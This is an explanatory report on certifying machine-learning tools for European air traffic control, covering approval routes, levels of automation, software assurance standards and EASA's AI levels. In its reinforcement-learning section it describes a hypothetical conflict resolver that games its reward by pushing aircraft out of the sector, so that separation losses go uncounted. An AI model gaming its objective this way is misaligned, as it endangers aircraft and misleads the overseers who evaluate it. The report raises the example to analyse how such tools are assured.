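# Certifying AI tools for air traffic management and assessing their level of automation

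## How air traffic tools are approved, and what a level of automation is

Air traffic management (ATM) consists of the services, people and systems that separate aircraft, sequence them and balance traffic with airspace and airport capacity. Licensed air traffic controllers do the moment-to-moment work. Software has supported them for decades, mostly by displaying traffic and warning of problems. Some newer tools use a model trained on recorded data to predict events, rank options or issue instructions. Before a European controller can work with such a tool, its maker and its buyer have to show that it is safe. Planners and regulators, including the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), want the scrutiny to depend partly on the tool's level of automation, meaning how the work and the authority over it are divided between tool and controller.

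Resolving a conflict between two aircraft involves several tasks that could be divided between a controller and an automated tool. Suppose two airliners in upper airspace are at the same altitude on crossing tracks and will pass three nautical miles apart in eight minutes. The usual en route minimum is five. The controller needs to know where both aircraft are and where they are heading, and has to work out from this that they will come too close. The controller then has to choose a remedy (turn one of them, climb the other, or wait a little and look again), get an instruction to a pilot, and check that the aircraft follows it.

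Software can take on any part of this. A tracking system can merge returns from several radars into one picture. A detection tool can project both paths forward and flag the pair. A resolution tool can propose that the second aircraft climb 1,000 feet, or list three ranked options. With a data link to the cockpit, the software could send the climb instruction itself while the controller watches.

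### How a new tool enters service in the EU

Two sets of rules apply to air traffic tools at once. One governs the design of the equipment, and the other governs operational changes made by the service provider, the organisation that runs air traffic services and is responsible for them.

Regulation 2017/373 governs changes to a provider's functional system, which EASA's *Easy Access Rules for ATM/ANS* (2024) defines as procedures, human resources and equipment organised together to perform a function. A conflict tool changes all three, since the provider installs software, rewrites the procedure for resolving conflicts and retrains its controllers. The provider must notify the competent authority, normally the national one, and supply further information on request. It must also inform other providers and, where feasible, airlines and other aviation companies that the change affects. EUROCONTROL,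 the intergovernmental organisation that supports European air traffic management, describes these duties in its workshop material *Notification* (2019). The authority then decides whether to review the provider's argument for the change. Romania's civil aviation authority, AACR, has a category of routine changes that it does not examine.

Providers of air traffic services must also carry out a safety assessment under points ATS.OR.205 and ATS.OR.210 of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2017/373* (2017). They measure the change against safety criteria, which are high-level goals based on what is new or different in the functional system. They then turn these criteria into detailed safety requirements. For the conflict tool, one criterion might be that aircraft in the sector lose separation no more often than before. The regulation prescribes no scheme for grading the severity of harm,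 so each provider must create its own.

EASA's *Comment-Response Document (CRD) 2023-05* (2025) lists the five regulations from 2023 that make up the framework for equipment. One of them, Delegated Regulation 2023/1768, sorts equipment into three routes.

| Route | Who attests to the design | Equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Certification | EASA, by issuing a certificate | Controller–pilot communications; air traffic control equipment that enables separation or prevents collisions |
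| Declaration of design compliance | The design or production organisation, under an EASA approval | Ground-to-ground communications, navigation, surveillance |
| Statement of compliance | The service provider, or an approved design or production organisation at its request | Flow and airspace management, weather, aeronautical information, remaining air traffic service equipment |

According to the recitals, air traffic control carries the greatest safety risk because controllers issue the instructions that keep aircraft apart and have the most complete view of the traffic. Navigation and surveillance services support that work but don't actively control separation, so a less demanding procedure is enough for them. The procedure for weather and flow management can be less demanding still.

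*Challenges and new Directions for the Certification of AI and Advanced Automation* (Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues) takes its definition of certification from Regulation 2018/1139, which describes it as formal recognition, after an appropriate assessment, that a product, organisation or person complies with the applicable requirements. For ATM equipment, EASA sets a certification basis, the list of specifications the design must meet, and the manufacturer demonstrates compliance with it. Each delivered unit comes with a release form in which the manufacturer states that the unit conforms to the approved design. Under the least demanding approval route, the provider itself runs the tests and signs the statement of compliance, and its national authority oversees the result.

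A clause of Regulation 2017/373 links the two regimes. EASA explains that if a product needs a certificate and has none, the provider may not integrate it into its functional system, outside narrow exemptions for urgent operational needs. But a certificate attests to the product's design and does not replace the provider's safety assessment. The provider must still argue that controllers in a particular sector, with their traffic and procedures, can work safely with that design. Most of what matters about the division of labour between human and machine is covered by the provider's assessment.

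### The route for a conflict-resolution tool

Under Article 4(1)(b) of the 2023 regulation, equipment supporting air traffic control needs a certificate "when enabling the separation of aircraft or the prevention of collisions". A tool that proposes how to keep two aircraft five miles apart fits those words well, so it almost certainly needs a certificate. This is an inference, because neither the article nor EASA's examples mention conflict-resolution tools.

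EASA's examples suggest that an advisory tool can count as enabling separation, even though the controller separates the aircraft with or without it. *Information Session on NPA2025-06* (Garcia-Chico, 2025) presented guidance that EASA had put out for consultation in October 2025, with a list of typical products and their approval routes. Safety nets (last-line alarms such as the short-term conflict alert) and monitoring aids both need certification, although they only warn. It would be odd to require less of a tool that tells the controller what to do about the conflict. Arrival and departure managers, which help controllers to sequence and space traffic efficiently, are listed under the statement of compliance, and EASA has specifications for extended arrival management and departure management under that heading.

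Manufacturers can choose which functions to include in a product, but the proposed guidance would have them use the strictest method that any of those functions requires. An arrival manager with a built-in conflict resolver would therefore need a certificate. However, Garcia-Chico described a provision for functions beyond those in the certification basis. The certificate does not cover these extra functions, and the manufacturer only has to show that they do not interfere with the certified ones. The guidance does not address whether a conflict resolver could enter service as an extra function inside a certified flight data processor, though Article 4 would seem to forbid it because the resolver itself supports separation.

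EASA would certify the tool against its *Detailed Specifications and Acceptable Means of Compliance & Guidance Material*. The first issue (2023) has specific requirements for four kinds of certified air traffic service equipment: flight data processing, surveillance data processing, data link applications and the guidance of aircraft on the ground. It has none for resolving conflicts. EASA's *NPA 2025-10* (2025) proposes an update. Where specific requirements are missing during the transition to the new rules, the general part applies and the manufacturer proposes its own technical specifications. EASA must also add special conditions if a novel or unusual design feature makes its specifications inadequate, which seems likely for a learned model.

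The general part is mostly about failure. The manufacturer considers how each function might fail (its output is missing, late, early, or something other than intended), traces the effect up through the system, and develops the software with a rigour that matches the severity of that effect. An analyst who cannot identify the specific nature of a failure should assume the worst credible effect. The few requirements on the human side are that the equipment must indicate messages and failures, and must have controls for switching it on and off and for handling information. None of these requirements becomes stricter as the software takes over more of the decision.

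For now, a provider can put the tool into operation without a certificate. Until 12 September 2028, equipment that requires certification can enter service with a statement of compliance with the general specifications and any specific ones that exist. From the following day, such equipment counts as certified under the regulation unless EASA finds that it falls short of the required level of safety, security, performance and interoperability. EASA has until 12 September 2030 to finish that evaluation. A learned conflict resolver introduced in January 2027 could therefore handle live traffic for more than three and a half years before EASA finishes evaluating its design. Until then, the checks would be the provider's own tests, its safety assessment and the national authority. EASA has said it will run pilot certifications with volunteer manufacturers before the transition ends.

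### From one scale to four

None of these routes depends on a level of automation. The idea comes from human factors research, and its best-known early form is a ten-point scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978 in a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles. The scale runs from a human doing everything to a computer acting with full autonomy. In the version that later authors usually quote, the points in between include, in ascending order, a computer that offers a complete set of options, one that suggests a single option, one that carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and one that acts unless the human objects in time.

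Luca Save, a human factors specialist at the consultancy Deep Blue, thought the two ends of the scale were of little practical use because fully manual and fully automated tasks are both rare in complex transport systems (*Not all or nothing, not all the same*, Save, 2014). Even a driverless metro depends on platform doors and isolated track to keep the outside world away, and on people who monitor it remotely. A second weakness is more relevant to the conflict between the two airliners. The ten points essentially describe how a human and a computer share a *decision*. They cover a tool that lists three remedies and one that makes the aircraft climb unless the controller vetoes it, but they have no natural place for the radar tracker or the conflict alert, which choose nothing.

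In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided tasks into four functions, based on a four-stage model of how people process information: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. A designer can automate each function to a different degree, so a system has a level of automation for each function instead of a single overall level.

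SESAR, the European research and deployment programme for modernising air traffic management, turned the idea into a practical tool, the Level of Automation Taxonomy (LOAT). The project team wanted to compare existing examples of automation and draw design principles from them, but had no scale for functions other than deciding. The team built LOAT from theory and from 26 examples in the cockpit and on the ground. LOAT is a matrix with one column for each of four functions: acquiring information (levels A0 to A5), analysing it (B0 to B5), deciding (C0 to C6) and acting (D0 to D8). In every column, level 0 is a human working unaided, and level 1 is a human using a non-automated aid such as paper.

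The table applies LOAT to two versions of the conflict tool, one that advises the controller, who then speaks to the pilot, and one that resolves the conflict itself. An assessor might well argue that some of the ratings should be one level higher or lower.

| Function | Advisory version | Automatic version |
|---|---|---|
| A. Acquiring information | Merges and filters radar tracks: A4 or A5 | The same |
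| B. Analysing information | Flags the conflict unprompted, by thresholds fixed in the design: B5 | The same |
| C. Deciding | Ranks three remedies and leaves the controller free to choose another: C2, automated decision support | Picks the remedy and informs the controller: C4, low-level automatic decision making |
| D. Acting | Leaves the controller to give the instruction by radio: D0 | Sends the instruction by data link while the controller can still interrupt: D6, medium-level automation |

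The profile (A5, B5, C2, D0) is more informative than a phrase like "decision support", but some boundaries between levels are not sharp. If the controller could only pick from the tool's list, the rating in column C would be C3, "rigid" decision support, instead of C2. With the same software, a controller who has eight minutes can look for a fourth remedy, but one who has ninety seconds may in practice have to pick from the list.

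The collision avoidance system TCAS tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft is dangerously close. On some Airbus aircraft the autopilot now flies this manoeuvre, which the pilot used to fly by hand. Save rates the decision C4 in both cases, and only the action level changes, from D2 to D6. The decision counts as automatic even when the pilot flies the manoeuvre, because TCAS indicates one directed action. An arrival manager, by contrast, gives advice that the controller "may decide to follow or not". By that logic, a conflict tool that displays a single remedy could be C2 in one control centre and C4 in another, if the second centre's procedures required controllers to comply. The level therefore depends on the functional system, so a manufacturer cannot determine it alone.

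Save also warned against reading the levels as a ranking of quality. Some medium-term conflict detection tools, which look further ahead than the alarms, analyse a possible conflict only when the controller asks. Others raise an alert by themselves, which is a higher level in column B. According to reports from validation trials, the higher level was preferable in simple airspace. Where many aircraft were climbing and descending, trajectory predictions were less accurate, the self-triggering tools produced more nuisance alerts, and the lower level was the better compromise.

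Something similar happened with two configurations of an arrival manager. One showed rough advice, such as "G" for gaining two minutes or more and "LL" for losing six or more. The other gave an exact ground speed and a time to begin the descent. Controllers working among mountains and other local constraints preferred the rough version because it left them several ways to reach the same result. If they could not follow the exact advice precisely, they could only ignore it. These observations come from a handful of systems, and Save gives no figures for them, but they suggest that a safety assessment has to consider a level of automation together with the airspace where controllers will use it.

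Comparing LOAT with the equipment rules also shows that the current approval route has little to do with automation. A short-term conflict alert only analyses information (column B), yet it must be certified. An arrival manager advises on what to do (column C), but it needs only a statement of compliance. The official text on EUR-Lex bases the route on the nature and risk of the service or on the function of the equipment. That is defensible, since a missed alarm can do more harm than a poor landing sequence, but any link between the level of automation and the degree of scrutiny has to come from outside these rules.

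LOAT's developers did not design it for that purpose. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Final Project Report* (2011) describes the project's output as guidance for human factors specialists who design and validate automation, most useful early in a project, and lists no direct contribution to standards. Regulators and planners have since created their own scales, including EASA's six AI levels (1A to 3B) and the levels in the 2025 European ATM Master Plan.

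### Two meanings of "adaptive"

All the ratings so far assume that the tool does not change. Developers often describe learned tools as "adaptive", a word used for two largely unrelated properties.

A tool may learn in service, which means that its model's parameters keep changing after deployment. Suppose the conflict tool retrains every night on the remedies that controllers chose during the day. In March it mostly proposes climbs, and by June it mostly proposes turns. It stays at C2 because the tool still proposes and the controller still decides, but the model is no longer the one that the manufacturer tested in February.

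Adaptive automation, by contrast, changes the division of labour during operation. An adaptive conflict tool might offer advice when there are six aircraft in the sector and send routine climb instructions itself when there are sixteen. Its rating would then change from C2 and D0 to something like C4 and D6 and back, perhaps several times in a shift, even though its model can stay frozen throughout.

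Lanzi and colleagues list continuous learning among the problems for regulation and standards, and dynamic task division among those of human–machine teaming. They also write that systems using machine learning "can adapt to changing conditions", but this need not involve continuous learning or dynamic task division. A model that has stopped learning and has a fixed role also gives different answers for different traffic.

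The two properties cause problems for different parts of the approval system. Learning in service is hard to reconcile with rules that attach approval to a design. The release form certifies that a product conforms to approved design data, but a model that retrains overnight no longer matches those data the next morning. For equipment on the lightest approval route, EASA counts new or modified software functions as a major change, which requires a new statement of compliance. It does not list new parameters within an existing function, and whether they should count is debatable. Under Regulation 2017/373, the provider would likewise have to decide whether each night's training is a change it must notify. Standards work has so far addressed an easier case. Lanzi and colleagues report that the joint EUROCAE and SAE group writing a standard for machine learning in aviation products concentrates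 on models that developers train first and then deploy in fixed form.

Adaptive automation with a frozen model does not cause this problem for the certificate, because the design does not change. However, the provider's safety assessment has to cover each division of labour the tool can adopt, as well as the switches between them, when a controller goes from deciding to supervising. Adaptive automation also complicates any plan to scale scrutiny by level, because a tool that spends most of the day at C2 and a few busy minutes at C4 has no single level. A regulator would have to say whether the highest level or the usual one counts.

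## Software assurance standards and machine-learned components

A certificate and a provider's safety assessment both depend on evidence that the software behaves as it should. For ground systems, the usual standard for that evidence is DO-278A, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011. EUROCAE, the European body that writes standards for aviation equipment, issues the equivalent standard, ED-109A. Both largely follow the method of DO-178C, the standard for software on board aircraft. Engineers grade the software by the harm it could do, write requirements for it, and show that the code and the tests match those requirements. A learned model can be graded like any other software, but difficulties arise when engineers try to write its requirements.

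### A conventional conflict detector under DO-278A

This example covers only the part of the conflict tool that detects conflicts. The hazard is that it misses the two airliners that will pass three miles apart in eight minutes. An analyst considers what else could prevent a collision (the controller's own scan, the short-term conflict alert, TCAS in both cockpits) and judges how severe the effect could still be. The result is an assurance level from AL1, the most demanding, to AL6. The example assumes AL3, which corresponds to level C for airborne software.

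The top-level requirement for a conflict detector might be to flag any two aircraft at the same altitude that will pass within five miles of each other in the next ten minutes. Engineers break this down into low-level requirements that a programmer can write code from. If r is the position of the second aircraft relative to the first, and v is its relative velocity, the time to closest approach is t = −(r·v)/|v|² and the distance at that moment is d = |r + tv|. If the second aircraft is 80 miles east and 3 miles north of the first, and closing due west at 10 miles a minute, then t is 8 minutes and d is 3 miles, so the detector raises a flag. Another low-level requirement is to discard pairs with a negative t, because they are already moving apart.

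Each of these requirements leads to a few lines of code. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Systems for Safety Critical Applications in Aerospace* (Sherifi, 2024) describes the principle in DO-178C as a trace in both directions, from every line of code to a requirement and back. The tests also come from the requirements, with one pair of aircraft passing at 4.9 miles, one at 5.1 and one moving apart. Engineers then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code these tests ran. At AL3 the tests have to run every statement. If a block of code for aircraft in holding patterns never ran, then a test or a requirement is missing, or the code serves no purpose. The measure works because a conventional program keeps its special cases in separate branches, so an untested case shows up as code that didn't run.

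### The same steps with a learned detector

The formula assumes that both aircraft hold their course and speed. It predicts poorly when one of them is climbing, because the climb depends on weight, wind and the airline's procedures. A manufacturer might therefore train a neural network on several years of recorded radar tracks. The hazard hasn't changed, so the detector is still at AL3.

A machine-learned component still has a top-level requirement, although it now has to allow for error (for example, flag at least 99.9% of conflicts). The detailed requirements below it are no longer written: nobody specifies how a heavy aircraft climbs on a hot day, because the network learns this from examples. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer observe that the intended behaviour emerges implicitly from training instead of from "shall" statements.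 The training data therefore serve as a specification, and an error in the data has the effect of an error in a specification.

Such errors are easy to make with air traffic data. Recordings contain very few pairs of aircraft that passed within five miles of each other, because controllers intervened first. To label a pair as a conflict, the manufacturer has to estimate what would have happened without the intervention, using another trajectory model that has errors of its own.

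Engineers also cannot trace a requirement to specific code in a neural network as they can in a conventional program. Suppose the separation minimum in a sector drops from five miles to three. In a conventional program, an engineer changes one constant and reruns the tests linked to it. For a neural network, the manufacturer relabels the data and retrains, which may change any of perhaps 50,000 parameters, none of which represents the separation minimum. Sherifi lists layers, neurons and weights among the elements that engineers cannot trace directly to specific requirements.

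Structural coverage fails in a different way, because it is too easy to achieve for a neural network. The network's code mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions, with few branches. As Bezzecchi and colleagues point out, every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can give 100% coverage. A test with one pair of airliners in level cruise could satisfy the criterion without checking how the network handles climbing traffic.

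Statistical testing can fill part of the gap. If the detector misses each conflict with probability p, the probability of no misses in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that p is below one in 10,000, the manufacturer needs that probability to be at most 0.05 when p is one in 10,000, which takes about 30,000 test conflicts with no misses. But the result applies only to traffic like that in the tests. A new route structure or aircraft type can undermine it even if the software stays the same.

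Sources disagree on whether randomness is part of the problem. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of its working group on artificial intelligence, attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI systems. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that the outputs are neither random nor unpredictable, and this seems right for a frozen detector, since similar tracks produce consistent answers. However, there is no written rule from which an engineer could work out the detector's answer for tracks that nobody has tested.

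*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites work showing that conventional assurance can accommodate machine learning up to level C for selected airborne uses, such as classifying runway signs, but calls standard verification insufficient at higher levels. Collins Aerospace and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) have agreed on a method of compliance at level D, one step below C, for a neural network that suggests cruise altitudes to pilots. The network replaced a computationally heavy algorithm, so Collins's engineers presumably had correct answers to compare it with, whereas a detector trained on recorded traffic has no such reference.

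### Harm without a failed component

The grading step also has a weakness, less to do with software, in that it relies on analysing failures. ARP4761 is the standard method for assessing the safety of aircraft systems. Its techniques include failure mode and effects analysis, in which an analyst lists the ways each component can fail and traces the consequences upwards, and fault trees, in which the analyst starts from the accident and works down to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Ground providers do their safety assessments under Regulation 2017/373 and need not use ARP4761, but EASA's general specifications for ground equipment have the same weakness because they also start from how functions fail.

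The learned detector may miss a departure that climbs unusually fast even though the computer is running, the radar data are correct and the network computes the same function as in testing. An analyst can add "detector gives no alert" to the fault tree as if it were a failure, but the tree does not help determine which traffic causes it or how often it occurs.

Fault trees also handle people poorly. Say the detector misses one conflict in 1,000 and a controller scanning without it misses one in 100. If the two are independent, both miss one conflict in 100,000. After a year of reliable alerts, though, the controller may scan less and overlook one in five of the conflicts that the tool misses. The combined rate is then one in 5,000, twenty times worse, and neither the tool nor the controller has broken down in any sense that the analysis would record. (The figures are invented, but the mechanism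 is a familiar one in automated work.)

Lanzi and colleagues argue that the techniques in ARP4761 can't deal sufficiently with dependencies and dynamics, and that safety "is not an intrinsic property of an AI-based system". They concede that the same limits apply to systems without AI. A conventional detector could also make a controller complacent. But they argue that machine learning makes the problem worse, partly through its novel features and partly because designers use it to replace more of what humans contributed.

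One alternative is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in which the analyst looks for ways a control action could cause harm by being absent, wrong, early or late, even if nothing has failed. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists a report in preparation on using STPA in the development and safety assessment of civil aircraft. The STPA report covers aircraft, so anyone assessing a control centre would have to adapt it.

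### ED-324, the standard in preparation

EUROCAE's working group WG-114 and the G-34 committee of SAE International, an engineering standards body, have worked together since 2019 on a standard for machine learning in aviation, which will be numbered both ED-324 and ARP6983. They first reviewed existing standards in *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021), which covers both airborne and ground-based systems. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the review lists DO-278A among the standards not designed for data-driven specifications.

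ED-324 supplements DO-278A by adding a layer between the assessment of the whole system and the assurance of individual pieces of software. This layer applies to the machine learning constituent. SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, defines the constituent as one or more models and the data processing needed to run them, treated as a single entity. For the conflict detector, this would be the network, the code that turns radar tracks into its inputs, and probably the code that turns its output into an alert. The controller's display would stay under DO-278A alone.

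Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the process as it stood in draft. For the detector it would run roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer writes requirements for the constituent and sets its architecture. These would cover the sectors, aircraft types and weather in which it has to work (its operational design domain) and the rates of missed conflicts and false alerts it may have.
2. It sets quality criteria for the data, collects and prepares the recordings, and divides them into sets for training, validation and testing.
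3. It builds and trains the model.
4. It checks that the requirements were the right ones, and then that the data, the processing and the trained model meet them.
5. It implements the model in software under the existing standard, and confirms that the installed version performs as the trained one did.

Developers usually train a model with different tools from those that run it in operation, and small numerical differences between them can change an answer near the alert threshold. Testing the software items separately cannot show whether the installed model behaves like the trained one, so developers have to compare the two in the last step, after the parts are integrated.

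This process replaces each step that no longer works. Requirements on the data replace detailed requirements on behaviour, records of how the manufacturer produced the model replace the trace to individual lines of code, and tests on separate data replace structural coverage. EASA's learning assurance objectives follow the same pattern. The substitutes are weaker in one respect, because an auditor can confirm that a given data set produced a given model but still can't identify the parameters responsible for a missed climb. Researchers have separately studied how to show that data represent the real operation and that performance will carry over to new traffic. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* announced the final report of a project on both questions, whose findings were to support EASA's rulemaking and its participation in WG-114.

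Bezzecchi and colleagues report a more basic objection from the FAA, which is concerned that the draft emphasises the development process over evaluation of the finished model. The FAA expects applicants to set requirements for measurable properties, such as expected error and sensitivity to small changes in the input, and to show that the deployed system meets them. Evidence about the process and evidence from testing complement each other, because a careful process can still produce a poor detector and good test results mean little if the source of the test data is unknown.

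The draft of the standard's first issue covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, and only models that stay fixed after training. It leaves out human factors and information security. The standard also cannot be used if the hazard assessment requires more than AL3 (level C for airborne software, or level 2 on the separate European scale for ground software).

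That ceiling links assurance to automation indirectly, even though the draft does not base the required assurance level on a level of automation. In the advisory version of the conflict tool, a controller can reject a bad proposal before it affects the aircraft. In the automatic version, the controller has to notice the error in time to interrupt. Because this safeguard is weaker, the same error can have a more severe effect, and the required assurance level may rise above AL3. A manufacturer could then have an approved method for the first version but none for the second, even if both use the same model.

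A manufacturer might try to get around the ceiling with a conventional backup. Sherifi describes runtime monitors that watch a model's inputs and outputs and switch to a simpler function when something looks wrong. For conflict detection, the system could run the geometric formula alongside the network and raise an alert whenever either finds a conflict. This would catch many of the network's misses, but it would also bring back every nuisance alert the formula produces for climbing traffic, and avoiding those alerts may have been the reason for buying a learned detector.

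The publication date of ED-324 has slipped repeatedly. In mid-2025 EUROCAE was aiming for the end of that year, but by August the target was June 2026. A first SAE ballot had closed in April with about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE had just opened its own consultation. The annual report gave a target of the third quarter of 2026. EUROCAE now lists ED-324 as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026, and the working group next meets on 7 December. A report on human factors also has a target of 31 December, while the supporting information and worked use cases are due in June 2027.

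EASA has a stake in the timetable because it cited the draft in its proposed rules on AI assurance. Until the final text is published, a manufacturer can prepare its data and records to follow the draft but cannot claim compliance. Tools from European research may be further behind. In *HUCAN*, a paper on a SESAR project about certifying advanced automation, Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues compared SESAR's validation framework with EASA's guidance and found that SESAR's had no direct counterpart to learning assurance. A research prototype can apparently go through years of validation with controllers without anyone producing the evidence about its data that an authority would want.

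### Learning in service

All of this evidence is about one particular set of parameters, so it no longer applies once the detector starts learning in service. Engineers decide on each change to other software and can explain its purpose, but nobody does this for the changes made by nightly retraining.

Contissa, Galli and colleagues (2024), in *Innovative approaches to approval and certification*, list the ability to learn from new data and changing conditions among the benefits AI offers automation. A detector that kept up with new aircraft types and routes would be useful.

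Overnight retraining is difficult to apply to conflict detection. When the tool flags a pair of aircraft, the controller separates them, and the recording shows them passing safely. If the training uses that recording without correction, it counts the alert as a false alarm. The better the detector and the controller work together, the more the model learns to stop alerting. A manufacturer can correct for this by estimating what would have happened without the controller's intervention, but then the safety of each update depends on that estimate, which nobody checks before the morning shift.

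Freezing the model is the simplest approach. ED-324 does this in its first issue, and the FAA separates "learned" from "learning" AI so that it can start with the former. The assurance evidence then continues to apply to the model in use. However, traffic can change and move outside a frozen detector's operational design domain. Freezing therefore requires monitoring and a way to replace the model when its performance declines.

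When each update needs re-approval, the manufacturer retrains the model offline, tests the new version and submits it as a change. In conventional software, an impact analysis can limit the work to the code that changed and whatever depends on it. Retraining can alter every parameter, so no part of the model can be exempted and the whole test set has to run again. The computing takes less time than reviewing the new data, updating the provider's safety assessment and waiting for the authority if it decides to review the change. This process looks manageable for two updates a year but not for nightly updates. Repeated use also makes a test set less reliable, because developers who keep choosing the version that scores best on it end up fitting the model to the test.

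A third approach is to agree the permitted changes in advance. The authority would approve the first model together with a plan for later versions that specifies which parameters may change, what data may be used in training, which tests each version must pass, and when the provider must return to the previous version. US law has allowed such plans for medical devices since 2022. They are harder to apply to air traffic tools because the limits apply to measured performance, so any weakness in the measurements also weakens the limits. Suppose the approved detector missed 20 of 30,000 test conflicts, two of them involving fast-climbing departures, and an update misses 15, 12 of them involving such departures. The update would pass a limit on total misses, even though it misses six times as many of the conflicts that the provider may have bought the tool to detect. A sound plan would need separate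 limits for each kind of traffic, and those kinds would have to be identified in advance.

Of these approaches, only freezing the model, with occasional re-approval, fits the standard as drafted. An advance plan might shorten the re-approvals, provided the manufacturer still trains and tests every version before it goes live. Unsupervised learning on live traffic would still fall outside the standard.

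### Reinforcement learning and generative models

The process in ED-324 assumes that each example has a right answer. This works for a tool that detects conflicts, since two aircraft either would have come within five miles of each other or would not, but it works much less well for a tool that chooses how to resolve them.

Developers often train such tools by reinforcement learning. A program, called an agent, tries actions in a simulator and receives rewards, and training steers it towards the actions that earn the most reward over the long term. Sherifi gives the underlying Bellman equation as V(s) = max [R(s, a) + γV(s′)]. The value V of a situation s is the reward R for the best available action a, plus the value of the next situation s′, discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1.

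In reinforcement learning, a reward takes the place of labelled examples. Say a conflict resolver loses 100 points for each loss of separation and one point for each instruction. It might learn to score well by sending both aircraft out of the sector early, so that they meet where the simulator no longer counts losses of separation. Checks on data quality would not catch this problem, because the resolver was not trained on a data set. The agent's own actions also determine which situations it meets in training and in operation, where each instruction changes the traffic that the next one has to deal with. Accuracy on a fixed list of separate cases is therefore weak evidence of how well it will handle a sequence of instructions.

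Sherifi cites a proposal for checking agents that learn by exploring. It has four parts: the agent respects set properties while exploring, it respects them when applying what it has learned, the simulator matches the real environment closely enough, and performance in the simulator carries over to the real environment. The last two are hard to meet in air traffic management because the simulator has to reproduce pilots and controllers as well as aircraft. An agent can be frozen after training like any other model, which removes the problem of learning in service but not these two difficulties. An agent that keeps learning in operation also keeps exploring, so it deliberately tries actions that may be worse than the best it knows.

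When a generative model summarizes a traffic situation, many different summaries can be correct, so a test set with one right answer per case doesn't define good performance. A fluent summary may also include an aircraft that isn't there. A manufacturer that builds on another company's general-purpose model may know little about the data used to train it, and would then be unable to complete most of the data management step.

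Lanzi and colleagues see "a systemic risk in overextending assurance requirements" from supervised models to these newer kinds. They note that current standardisation work centres on models for detection and classification, and they call for dedicated methods to address hallucinations (false content that a model presents as fact) and the emergent behaviour of reinforcement learning. They make this point briefly in their conclusions, without working through a case, and HUCAN's own toolbox contains no methods for learning assurance. The working group's plans support their view, at least for reinforcement learning. The group intends to cover reinforcement learning in a second issue of ED-324, and EUROCAE lists an analysis of the gaps for June 2027. The same list has no document on generative models.

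## EASA's AI levels and the duties attached to them

How much of this evidence EASA asks for depends on two ratings. The assurance level reflects the harm that a failure could cause, as it does for conventional software. The AI level reflects how a learned tool and its user divide the work and the authority over it. The equipment rules do not cover that division, so European approval guidance addresses it through the AI level.

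EASA began its AI programme with a roadmap in February 2020 and updated the roadmap in 2023 as *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0*. The programme mainly produces concept papers, in which the agency sets out, ahead of binding rules, what it expects to ask of applicants. EASA has already applied these papers to certification projects through special conditions. It defined the six levels in concept paper Issue 02, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, published in March 2024.

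### The six levels

| Level | Question that separates it from the level below | User's authority | Air traffic example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, human augmentation | None (the tool gathers or analyses information) | Full | A learned detector flags two airliners on crossing tracks |
| 1B, human assistance | Does it help the user choose a course of action? | Full | A resolver ranks three remedies; the controller picks one and radios it |
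| 2A, cooperation | Does it act automatically, while the user can check and override everything it does? | Full | The controller picks a remedy and the tool sends it by data link |
| 2B, collaboration | Does it make some decisions on its own authority and renegotiate tasks with the user in real time? | Partial | The tool handles overflights while the controller handles descents, and they swap aircraft as traffic changes |
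| 3A, safeguarded automation | Is the user's override limited to cases where safety requires it, after an alert? | Limited | A system separates night traffic in several sectors; a supervisor steps in when it raises an alarm |
| 3B, non-supervised automation | Is there no user at all? | None | A system separates drones with no controller assigned |

The examples are illustrations, because most of EASA's examples for the boundaries come from the cockpit. Authority here means the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval.

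EASA's levels start from the same four functions as LOAT but combine them into a single scale. Level 1A covers everything that LOAT separates in its columns for acquiring and analysing information. A detector that raises alerts unprompted therefore has the same AI level as one that responds only when the controller asks, although Save reported that the difference mattered a good deal in airspace with many climbing aircraft.

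A tool that shows only one remedy can still be 1B, as long as the controller can accept or amend that remedy. The boundary between 1B and 2A is less clear. EASA places a tool that automatically carries out the user's own decision in 2A, but states in a note in the same passage that automatic action is allowed at Level 1 and is irrelevant to the classification. Assessors have since found this and other points ambiguous.

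At both 2A and 2B, the allocation scheme, which is the whole set of tasks that could go to either the human or the tool, is fixed. The levels differ in the allocation pattern, which is who has which tasks at a given moment. At 2A the pattern is also set in advance, so the data link tool always sends and the controller always chooses. At 2B the pattern changes during the work, so the tool must be able to communicate with the controller and maintain a shared picture of the traffic. In 2024, before the current generation of language models, EASA thought that existing technology might be good enough for Levels 1 and 2A, but that 2B would probably need further breakthroughs in communication and reasoning.

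### How an applicant classifies a tool

The procedure in Issue 02 starts with the people who will use the tool. For the resolver that ranks three remedies, it would go like this:

1. The applicant lists the end users, with their roles, responsibilities and expected expertise. Here they are the controller who talks to the aircraft and perhaps a colleague who plans the sector's traffic.
2. It names the goals and high-level tasks that each user performs with the tool, such as "resolve conflicts between aircraft in the sector".
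3. It decides what counts as the system. In ATM the relevant definition is that of the functional system, which includes people and procedures.
4. It writes a concept of operations, which describes who does what in each scenario, including scenarios where the tool works badly, and the conditions in which the tool may operate.
5. It breaks the system down into functions and assigns each one to a learned or a conventional component.
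6. It picks the level and justifies the choice.

As with a LOAT rating, a manufacturer will struggle to finish this alone.

For the last step, EASA warns applicants against dividing the system too finely. The applicant classifies the task that the controller and the tool share, which here is choosing a remedy. Software inside the resolver may discard hundreds of candidate manoeuvres before it displays three. Viewed separately, that function might seem to belong at 2B or higher because it makes decisions automatically, but nobody expects the controller to supervise it.

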